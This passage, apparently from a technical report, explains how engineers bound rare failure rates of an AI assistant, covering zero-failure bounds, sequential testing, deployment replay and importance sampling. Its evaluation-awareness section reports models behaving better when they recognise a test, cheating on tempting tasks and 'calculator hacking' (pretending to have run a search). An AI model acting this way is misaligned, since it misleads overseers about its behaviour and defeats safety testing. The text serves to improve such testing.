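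Statisticians describe this likeness with a correlation ρ. It is 0 if replies to the same prompt are no more alike than replies to different prompts, and 1 if all replies to a prompt have the same outcome. With m replies per prompt, n replies are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. If ρ is 0.5, the clinic's sample is worth

30,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 30,000 / 50.5 ≈ 594

trials, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200.

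A simple case shows why repeated replies to the same prompt add less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose a few prompts are dangerous and produce a violation half the time, while all others never do. Replies to the same prompt then have a correlation of about 0.5. A hundred replies to a dangerous prompt will almost certainly reveal it, so the test amounts to checking 300 prompts once each. Finding no dangerous prompts shows that at most about 1% of prompts are dangerous. Since those fail half the time, the violation rate is at most about 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

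When there are no violations, the formula is only a rough guide, because different patterns of failure can have the same correlation. If the prompts' individual failure rates follow a beta distribution, a common assumption, the same clean replies count as about 1,560 trials instead of 594.

Engineers also can't estimate the correlation from a sample with no violations. The estimate compares how much outcomes vary between prompts with how much they vary within each prompt, and here they don't vary at all. Engineers could borrow an estimate from an earlier version that did commit violations, but the new version may fail in a different pattern. The safe choice is to count each prompt as one trial, which gives an upper bound of 1% from the 300 prompts, whatever the correlation. Using the same budget for more prompts and fewer replies to each would tighten the bound.

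The prompts may also be related. If the engineers wrote 300 prompts by varying ten stories, or took them from ten patients, the number of independent trials may be closer to ten than to 300.

Repeated sampling is still useful for finding inconsistent behaviour. For example, *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind test (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers checked whether each of 18 models answered correctly across repeated runs and across all the variants in a family.

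The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. They succeeded at least once on every family, but succeeded every time on only 85.8% of families on average. The best score was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

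Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, so the test contains more difficult cases than a random sample would. These figures therefore do not estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. The test also measures correctness rather than forbidden behaviour.

The researchers' treatment of uncertainty does apply in the clinic. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes how they calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole families 10,000 times, which keeps related questions together. This method fails for a perfect score because every resample is also perfect, so the interval has no width. The zero-failure bound still works, and for 136 families without a failure it gives an upper limit of 2.2% on the failure rate, provided that the families are a random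 sample of the questions of interest.

### Stopping when the results look good

The bound also depends on how the engineers decide when to stop. Suppose the true violation rate is 3 in 10,000, and the clinic wants to show that it is lower. The engineers run 10,000 sessions and pass the system if all are clean, which happens 5% of the time. If they find one violation, they continue to 15,800 sessions, because one violation in that many gives the same upper limit as none in 10,000. If they find a second, they continue to 21,000.

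Each of these three tests alone has a 5% chance of passing the system. The chance that at least one passes it is 9.4%, because the engineers have three chances to get a passing result, and more chances would raise the figure further. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, cite the extreme case, in which somebody who checks an ordinary significance test continuously and indefinitely is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

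Checking the results before the test ends does not weaken the evidence if the first violation always ends the test with a failure. A system that commits violations in 3 of every 10,000 sessions has only a 5% chance of reaching 10,000 clean sessions, however often the engineers check. The evidence does become weaker if they continue after a violation and then choose when to stop.

Anytime-valid methods allow engineers to continue without losing the guarantee. Zhou and colleagues explain them as a series of bets. The engineers start with one unit of imaginary money and bet that the violation rate is below the tolerated rate p₀. They also choose a lower rate p₁ that they hope is closer to the truth. After each session, they multiply their money by

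(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) if the session is clean, or p₁ / p₀ if it contains a violation.

Their money therefore grows slightly after each clean session and shrinks sharply after a violation. If the true rate is p₀ or higher, the bets do not make money on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The engineers can check their total after every session and pass the system as soon as they have 20 units, with at most a 5% chance of passing a system they should have rejected.

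If the clinic sets p₁ at a tenth of its tolerated rate for leaks, it needs about 12.1 million clean sessions to reach 20 units, modestly more than the 10.9 million for the ordinary test. A violation divides its money by ten, and it then needs about 9.3 million more clean sessions to recover. If it instead sets p₁ at zero, it needs only 10.9 million clean sessions, but one violation leaves it with no money, so the first violation ends the test.

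Zhou and colleagues developed their method for a harder problem, in which the auditor also uses earlier results to choose the next case. Cases chosen this way are not a random sample, so they cannot support a claim about the average violation rate. The method instead tests whether any sufficiently common group of inputs has a success rate below a chosen threshold. In their experiments, a group was sufficiently common if it made up at least 5% of inputs.

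The auditor bets against two opposing hypotheses. The first is that no failing group exists, and the auditor wins this bet by finding one. The second is that the auditor's search will settle on a failing group within a fixed number of cases. If the auditor wins the bet against this second hypothesis, the system passes the audit.

An auditor can show that a system fails as soon as the evidence is strong enough, sometimes after about 20 cases. But Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can usefully pass a system before the testing budget runs out, because an auditor who learns from every result might find the failing group in the next case.

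One test of the method used a program that extracts patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes with a language model. The program's output matched human annotations on 88% of 2,268 items, but its accuracy in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. With a threshold of 83%, the automatic auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given the categories.

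Passing an audit shows only that this auditor found no failing group. In simulations where a failing group existed, auditors with fixed sampling plans often missed it and passed the system. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass rules out a failing group only if the auditor is certain to eventually find any that exists, and only in the limit as the budget grows. The clinic's dangerous inputs may also make up far less than 5% of its sessions.

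### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced the problem of sample size decades before language models existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it seems, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

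*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failure must be 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement, they would have to test for three times as long without a failure.

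Engineers had hoped to shorten testing with reliability growth models, which use the times between past failures to predict how reliable a program will be after further repairs. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose probability of failure per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

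Littlewood and Strigini explain that later repairs take so long because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so testers remove them early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves the program less. In one military command system, testers needed 22 hours of running for every hour of mean time to failure after 40 failures, and about 70 hours after 130 failures. Data from some other large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

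The clinic has an advantage over an aircraft manufacturer because it can run test sessions much faster than real ones occur. In Butler and Finelli's example, testing takes 1.14 million years if the system receives ten inputs a second and each takes a tenth of a second to test. If the system receives one input a day and testing is equally fast, it takes 1.3 years. They thought this was little help for flight control, which can't slow down its inputs. But if a simulated session with the clinic's assistant lasts a minute, 1,000 copies running in parallel could complete 10.9 million sessions in under eight days.

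Checking the results is then harder than producing them. A detector with a 6% false-positive rate would raise about 656,000 alarms in 10.9 million harmless sessions, and somebody would have to read them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of the debate 20 years later, make a similar point about software in general. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but there were still doubts about the test equipment and the program that judged the results. If the clinic's simulated mail server differs from the real one, running more clean sessions does not reduce the resulting error.

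They also correct a common misreading of their earlier work, which other writers cite as proof that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. That work set no such limit. The failure probability engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence they can collect about it and the confidence they require. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for a system designed 20 years earlier.

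### What a prior can add

The 95% in a 95% bound describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound, not the probability that this system's violation rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, engineers need Bayesian statistics. They start with a prior, a distribution that expresses how probable each rate seems before testing, and update it with the results.

If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely under the prior, then after n clean trials there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is again about 3 / n. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100% and produces a limit of about 1.9 / n, which is the same order of magnitude.

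A prior based on real knowledge can save a lot of testing. Suppose an earlier version of the assistant completed 5 million sessions without a failure. If the engineers believe that the new version behaves identically, they can count those sessions in full and run only 5.9 million more. But they need separate grounds for that belief, because the sessions are evidence about the old version. If the new version uses a different model, the old sessions may be very weak evidence about it.

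The prior matters most when somebody wants to conclude that the rate is exactly zero. Suppose the engineers initially give zero a probability of 50% and spread the other 50% evenly over all rates up to 100%. After 10,000 clean sessions, the probability of zero rises to 99.99%. This is not near-proof of absence, because the figure is so high mostly as a result of the prior giving almost no weight to rates that are low but not zero.

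Now suppose, with the same 10,000 clean sessions, that the only alternative to a violation rate of zero is one in a million sessions. A system with that rate would complete 10,000 sessions without a violation about 99% of the time, so the clean record hardly distinguishes the two possibilities. The probability that the rate is zero rises only from 50% to about 50.2%.

For the program that checks commands, engineers can defend a substantial prior probability that the failure rate is zero, because they have a proof. In their review, Littlewood and Strigini recommend treating evidence of good engineering practice similarly, as a reason to think a program may be free of faults rather than as a measure of how often it fails. For doses, such a prior is hard to defend, because only masking can reduce the chance of a forbidden reply to exactly zero.

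Careful use of priors also shows the doubt that remains. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe that more supporting evidence should increase confidence in a claim about a failure rate, but can rarely remove all doubt. The clinic could, for instance, report how its conclusion changes under three different priors. If a sceptical colleague's prior leads to a much higher upper limit on the failure rate, the conclusion depends more on the prior than on the tests.

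### Why testing restarts after a fix

Suppose the clinic's test reveals a leak in the first 6 million sessions. The engineers rewrite the assistant's instructions to prevent it, then run another 5 million sessions without a violation. They cannot report 11 million sessions with the only leak repaired, because the first 6 million tested a different system. The 5 million clean sessions support an upper bound on the new system's violation rate of about 6 in 10 million, more than twice the tolerated rate.

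Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why a system's record from before a repair does not carry over to the repaired version. The repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system. The only way they saw for engineers to become confident that the repaired version was at least as reliable as the old one was to run it for a long time without a failure. The concern applies strongly to language models, since a new sentence in the instructions can change the probability of every reply.

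The engineers also need new test sessions, because if they tune the instructions until the assistant passes the sessions it failed before, those sessions are no longer a random sample of what it will face. Testing repeatedly also makes a lucky pass more likely. A version that fails at the tolerated rate has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so on average one in 20 such versions will pass. The engineers can allow for this by dividing the 5% among the versions they plan to test. With 20 versions, each would need about 21.9 million clean sessions instead of 10.9 million.

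Some repairs can only remove violations. If the engineers add a rule to the mail gateway that blocks more messages and changes nothing else, including what the assistant learns about blocked messages, the new leak rate can't exceed the old one. The old sessions can then still be used to limit the new rate, but the leak found in them must be counted. One violation in 6 million sessions gives an upper limit of about 7.9 per 10 million sessions for the old system, and the same limit holds for the repaired one.

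## Drawing test cases that resemble real use

An upper limit on the violation rate applies only to the population from which engineers drew their trials. For example, a limit calculated from sessions in English does not cover patients who write in Tagalog.

Suppose the tests include every kind of session that occurs in real use, and the assistant treats each kind the same way in both, but some kinds are up to c times as common in use as in the tests. No kind can then contribute more than c times as much to the real violation rate as to the tested one, so

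rate in use ≤ c × rate in tests.

If Tagalog sessions make up 1% of real use but 0.1% of the tests, and no other kind of session is more under-represented, c is 10. A limit of 3.3 in a million from the tests then becomes 3.3 in 100,000 for real use.

Missing kinds of session do more damage. If a share w of real sessions has no counterpart in the tests, and b is the limit for the rest, the tests establish only that

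rate in use ≤ (1 − w) × b + w.

If 1% of patients attach a photograph and no test session includes one, the limit stays above 1% no matter how many clean sessions the engineers run.

### Where test cases come from

| Source | Resemblance to the clinic's use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that engineers write | Low | They mostly cover failures that engineers already expect |
| Users that a model simulates | Moderate | A model may not write as patients do |
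| Public chats | Real people, but with other needs | The chats may be years old |
| Replayed traffic | High, for past use | The old conversation cannot react to the new replies |
| Limited release | Highest | Violations harm real patients |

Written prompts are still the best way to test rare, severe situations. Limited release is realistic but slow. If the clinic gave the new assistant 1% of its planned traffic, or 100 sessions a day, collecting the 911,000 clean sessions needed to meet its target for drug doses would take 25 years.

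The clinic could also run the new assistant alongside the old one without sending the new one's replies or emails. This harms nobody, but patients respond to the old assistant, so engineers learn only how the new one would have answered each message. Replaying stored conversations has the same limitation but is much faster.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest published test of replay is Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI released in June 2026. Their method has five steps:

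1. They sample users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeping everything up to that message and deleting the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed.
4. A model grades each reply for every listed kind, and the share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders measure the rates in real traffic.

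The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of disallowed content, such as hate, and misaligned actions, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

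The GPT-5.4 forecasts were the only ones made before the researchers saw the outcomes. The team registered a first set before the release in March. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the real rates.

Most forecasts were fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

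The method also predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the same 13. Each case is a combination of a category and a release. The cases involve only seven categories, all of disallowed content, because the difficult prompts don't cover misaligned actions.

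Three of the older test's six misses were ties, where it found no extremist content in any of the models and so could not predict a direction. Without those three cases, the scores are 9 of 10 and 7 of 10, a much smaller difference. Counting the ties as misses is still defensible, because a test that returns zero for every model is a poor guide to change.

Overall, replay did not beat the simplest forecast, which is that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories in GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues explain that many rates hardly changed, and that the simulation has errors even when nothing changes. Replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This is less useful than it might be, because nobody knows before a release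 which categories those will be.

Replay's advantage over difficult prompts also shrank after the researchers corrected an error that had put the older test at a disadvantage. Replay gave the better estimate in 8 of 9 categories before the correction and in 6 of 9 after it. The researchers made the correction after seeing the outcomes and advise against treating the result as confirmatory, although it is still nominally significant (p = 0.047).

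### The worst forecast

GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. In the model before GPT-5.4, the rate was 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies. Replay predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in production, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated surroundings. The simulated surroundings accounted for most of the largest errors, apparently including this one. If they had been simulated perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

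The researchers suspect the main fault was in the software that ran the model, which differed from the production software and which they have since replaced. Simulating tools is a deeper problem. The results of a web search or the contents of a file may change within a month, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

For coding agents, a second model simulated the tools' responses. It had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator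 and the judge, so a different judge might notice more.

If the clinic's simulated mail server accepts every message, engineers will not learn what the assistant does when the real one rejects an attachment.

### How rare a behaviour replay can detect

The paper puts the smallest detectable rate for new kinds of misbehaviour in the check after release, which covered about 700,000 conversations, at 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. The researchers assumed that they would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in their audit. At the smallest detectable rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average, with a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. Allowing for up to ten new behaviours brings the total risk of missing one to 5%.

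In its shorter account, OpenAI gives a lower figure, writing that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The difference may be because measuring a known behaviour takes fewer cases than discovering an unknown one. The clinic's limits are lower than both figures. Its limit for doses is about a ninth of the paper's smallest detectable rate, and its limit for leaks is about a hundredth.

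The only new misbehaviour in the period was calculator hacking, and the audit would have found it in GPT-5.1 before release. This result is limited evidence of what else the audit would catch, because calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour.

Replay tests single replies, but the clinic's limits apply to whole sessions, so the clinic would also have to convert the result. If sessions average five replies, the rate per session is at most five times the rate per reply. To stay below 3.3 in a million sessions, the assistant can state a dose in at most 6.6 in 10 million replies. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those experiments concerned more frequent misbehaviour.

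### What outsiders can do with public chats

Only the company that runs a system can replay its private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations. The researchers had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misaligned behaviour with those in production.

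Forecasts based on the old chats were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time, even though the behaviours' rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. In Williams and colleagues' version of the comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

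Outsiders usually cannot read a model's reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned actions only from 3.6 to 4.0, but errors for one category, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled.

WildChat was much less useful for work with tools. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected to such work as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The clinic could use public chats to test how its assistant answers questions about medicines, but those chats contain almost nothing like the assistant's work with records and email.

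Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the chats to rank 15 models from four companies. They compared the ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This agreement may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about serious risks, or that Petri's overall scores depend largely on common, minor failures. The researchers do not know which explanation is right, so an outsider should not treat a good ranking on everyday chats as evidence about rare and severe violations.

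### Evaluation awareness

Even a test with realistic content can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Researchers measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by asking a model to classify transcripts as tests or real use, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or examining its internal activations.

Williams and colleagues applied three measures to GPT-5.2. The last column gives the range across six groups of traditional tests.

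| Measure | Real use | Replayed traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| The reasoning considers how others will check or grade the work | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The classifier mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Its mistakes on real conversations often involved schoolwork or people trying out the model.

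These figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations, which is the easiest case. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that an older model wrote. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that which model wrote a real transcript affects whether other models take it for a test. All the models they asked considered conversations by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages did not remove these differences. They recommend using conversations by a model from the same family as the new model.

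Li and colleagues also compared how well 12 models could tell test transcripts from real ones, using 746 transcripts. They measured how often a model gave a random test transcript a higher score than a random real one, counting ties as half. The models ranged from 76% to 89%, and chance would give 50%. Li and colleagues tracked models from three companies over time, and each company's newest model did best.

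### Why good behaviour in a recognised test proves little

Suppose a model never commits a violation when it recognises a test, and recognises a share a of the trials. If θ is its violation rate the rest of the time, the rate in testing is (1 − a)θ. An upper limit b from the tests then gives

θ ≤ b / (1 − a).

After 10,000 clean sessions, b is 3 in 10,000. If the model recognises 5% of the sessions as tests, the limit on θ is slightly higher, at 3.2 in 10,000. If it recognises 99%, the limit is 3%. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no limit, because a safe model and a dangerous one would both pass.

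The formula assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every session as a test, which is optimistic. In one of the traditional tests, which invited the model to sabotage a safety evaluation, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 43.7% of runs. In many of the other traditional tests, it never did. A stranger's email asking for a patient's file also looks like a test, so the model might recognise few sessions as tests overall but most of those in which it could leak a record.

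Several experiments have directly changed a model's awareness of being tested to see how this affects its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Similarly, an Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that misaligned behaviour increased moderately when researchers suppressed one internal signal of being tested.

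In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a single sentence to tell Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The model's rate of cheating on a task designed to tempt it fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice describes the findings as very tentative.

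Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it.

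*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of safety. So if a clinic adds "this is a test" to its prompts and finds no change, it has not shown that awareness of being tested is harmless.

Measuring how often a model is aware of being tested does not show how that awareness affects the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activations and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed the results.

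Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to rule out test awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no written signs of awareness in most of the open models it examined. The problem extends beyond American companies. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports research in which Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

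More realistic tests help somewhat. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compared DISH, a new method of generating audits, with Petri on 24 coding scenarios. The five models under test judged the DISH version more realistic in 62% to 82% of comparisons, but it may still be distinguishable from real use.

### Checks for mismatch

To run the check that explained OpenAI's largest errors, the clinic's engineers can replay last month's conversations with the assistant that originally handled them and compare the new replies with the real ones. Violations are too rare for this comparison, so the engineers should compare the rates of common events, such as opening a record, sending an email, refusing a request or receiving an error. If scripts time out in 2% of real sessions but never in the replay, the test environment doesn't match the real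 one.

They can then run the same model in the same test environment on two sets of conversations, one from the spring and one from last week. A difference in the results shows that patients' requests have changed. The engineers need both checks because the two kinds of error can cancel out and make a forecast look accurate by luck.

In OpenAI's data, the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' instructions during those weeks may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues concluded that the most recent traffic is probably the best source of test cases. But a clinic that draws its test cases in July from only the previous week's sessions will have few questions about flu.

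Engineers can also train a classifier to distinguish test sessions from real ones and fix the differences it finds, though a better classifier might still find others. The aim is for models to suspect they are being tested equally often in tests and in real use, since the rate will not be zero in either. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, tool errors and unexpected changes to files can make a model suspect a test even in real deployments.

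A model can also mistake a test for real use and still behave differently once deployed. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that is realistically tested on designing a company's security but will be deployed to do something else. If the clinic tests its assistant on report requests from doctors and then opens it to patients, the results would not be relevant to how it treats patients, even if the test contained no sign that it was a test.

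### Cases that no past traffic contains

Replaying stored conversations cannot test uses that have not happened yet. Suppose the clinic lets its assistant create calendar invitations. No stored conversation includes one, and patients will start asking for different things once they know it can book appointments. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results across GPT-5 models are not evidence that replay would still work after such an abrupt change in what a model can do.

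New users cause the same problem. If a new branch brings in 5% of all sessions, and its patients' needs or languages differ from those in the tests, the formula at the start of this section gives a limit above 5%. The engineers can write cases for the new branch or simulate its patients, but both are guesses until real sessions arrive. They can also restrict use to what they have tested, for example by sending all messages in untested languages to a receptionist, which directly reduces w from the first day.

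Attackers are harder to sample because they adapt to the system. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as a separate method alongside fixed tests and monitoring. Three months of traffic without an attack do not show how the assistant would respond to one, and no sampling plan can assign a probability to a trick invented next year. The clinic therefore has to rely mainly on barriers outside the model to protect its records.

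## Estimating failure rates too small to sample directly

Random trials become very expensive when violations are rare, however closely the trials resemble real use. If engineers run n independent trials and the violation rate is p, they find about np violations. The typical error of their estimate, as a share of the true rate, is about

1 / √(np).

An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 violations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, finding that many takes about a million trials. At 1 in 100,000, it takes about ten million, the figure *SCARCE* (2026) gives. If the clinic's assistant leaked one record a year, measuring its rate this precisely would take 365 million sessions, or a century of the planned traffic. The zero-failure bound needs only 10.9 million sessions because it puts an upper limit on the rate without measuring it.

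Several newer methods estimate low rates with far fewer trials. Most make violations artificially common and then calculate their rate in the original system.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, engineers draw trials from a distribution in which the violation is common, then reweight them to recover its true probability. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives reply y to a certain prompt, and q(y) the probability that an altered copy of the model gives it. Let Φ(y) be 1 if the reply contains a violation and 0 if it does not. The probability of a violation is then

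μ = Σ p(y) Φ(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × Φ(y).

The second sum is an average over replies from the copy, so the engineers can estimate it by drawing N replies from the copy, giving each violating reply the weight p(y) / q(y), and dividing the total weight by N. They can calculate the weights because both models assign a probability to every token. The estimate is unbiased (correct on average over many repetitions) as long as the copy can produce every violating reply that the original can.

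Suppose a patient asks about a painkiller, and the assistant can state a dose in only two ways.

| Reply | Probability in the original | Probability in the copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take two tablets" | 8 in a million | 40% | 0.00002 |
| "Take 500 mg" | 2 in a million | 10% | 0.00002 |
| Anything without a dose | 99.999% | 50% | Not counted |

The true probability of a dose is 10 in a million. Of 1,000 replies from the copy, about 500 state one, so the estimate is

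500 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.00001,

which is correct. Its typical error is about 3%, and plain sampling would need about 100 million replies to match that. The example is unusually favourable, because the copy makes both wordings more common by the same factor of 50,000.

### A less safe copy of the model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this method to estimate how often models comply with harmful requests. They first showed that checking only one reply per request can miss harmful replies. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

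| Model | One reply, always choosing the most probable token | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this rise may come from errors by the model that judged the replies. If that model wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests that each had 10,000 harmless replies.

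To make the altered copy, they found a direction in the model's internal activations associated with refusal, much as Nazeri and colleagues found one for harmful replies. Partly removing this direction makes the model refuse less. Changing activations this way is called steering.

Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but they resemble the original model's replies less, so the weights vary more. Two adjustments keep the copy closer to the original. The original model can contribute to the choice of every token, and it can generate the rest of the reply after the first few tokens. Those later tokens have the same probability under both models, so they do not affect the weight. A program chose the settings using 10% of the requests.

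The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and for invented facts in answers to innocuous questions, and it saved the most replies where these behaviours were rarest.

This check covers only moderately rare events. The plain estimates came from 10,000 replies per request, and the comparison left out requests for which none of those replies was harmful. Some of the importance-sampling estimates were far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. A sample of 10,000 replies is too small to confirm estimates that low.

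### The effect of rewording a question

Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For example, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million when it was asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% when it was asked how to spread such beliefs "most potently".

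Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording, but sampling replies directly confirmed that much of it was real. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 replies to each, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings.

The clinic therefore can't rely on an estimate for one wording of a patient's question. If one question in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dose, the overall violation rate is at least one in a million, even if no other question produces one.

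Importance sampling reduces the number of replies needed for each question, but not the number of questions. If nearly all the risk comes from one question in 100,000, a test with 1,000 random questions will miss it 99% of the time, however precisely the engineers estimate the probability of failure on each question.

### When the copy misses a route to failure

An importance-sampling estimate can be far too low and still look precise. Suppose the clinic's engineers use a different copy, which states a dose in milligrams half the time but says "take two tablets" only once in a million replies. The weights become

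The ratio is 2 in a million / 50% = 0.000004 for "Take 500 mg" and 8 in a million / 1 in a million = 8 for "Take two tablets".

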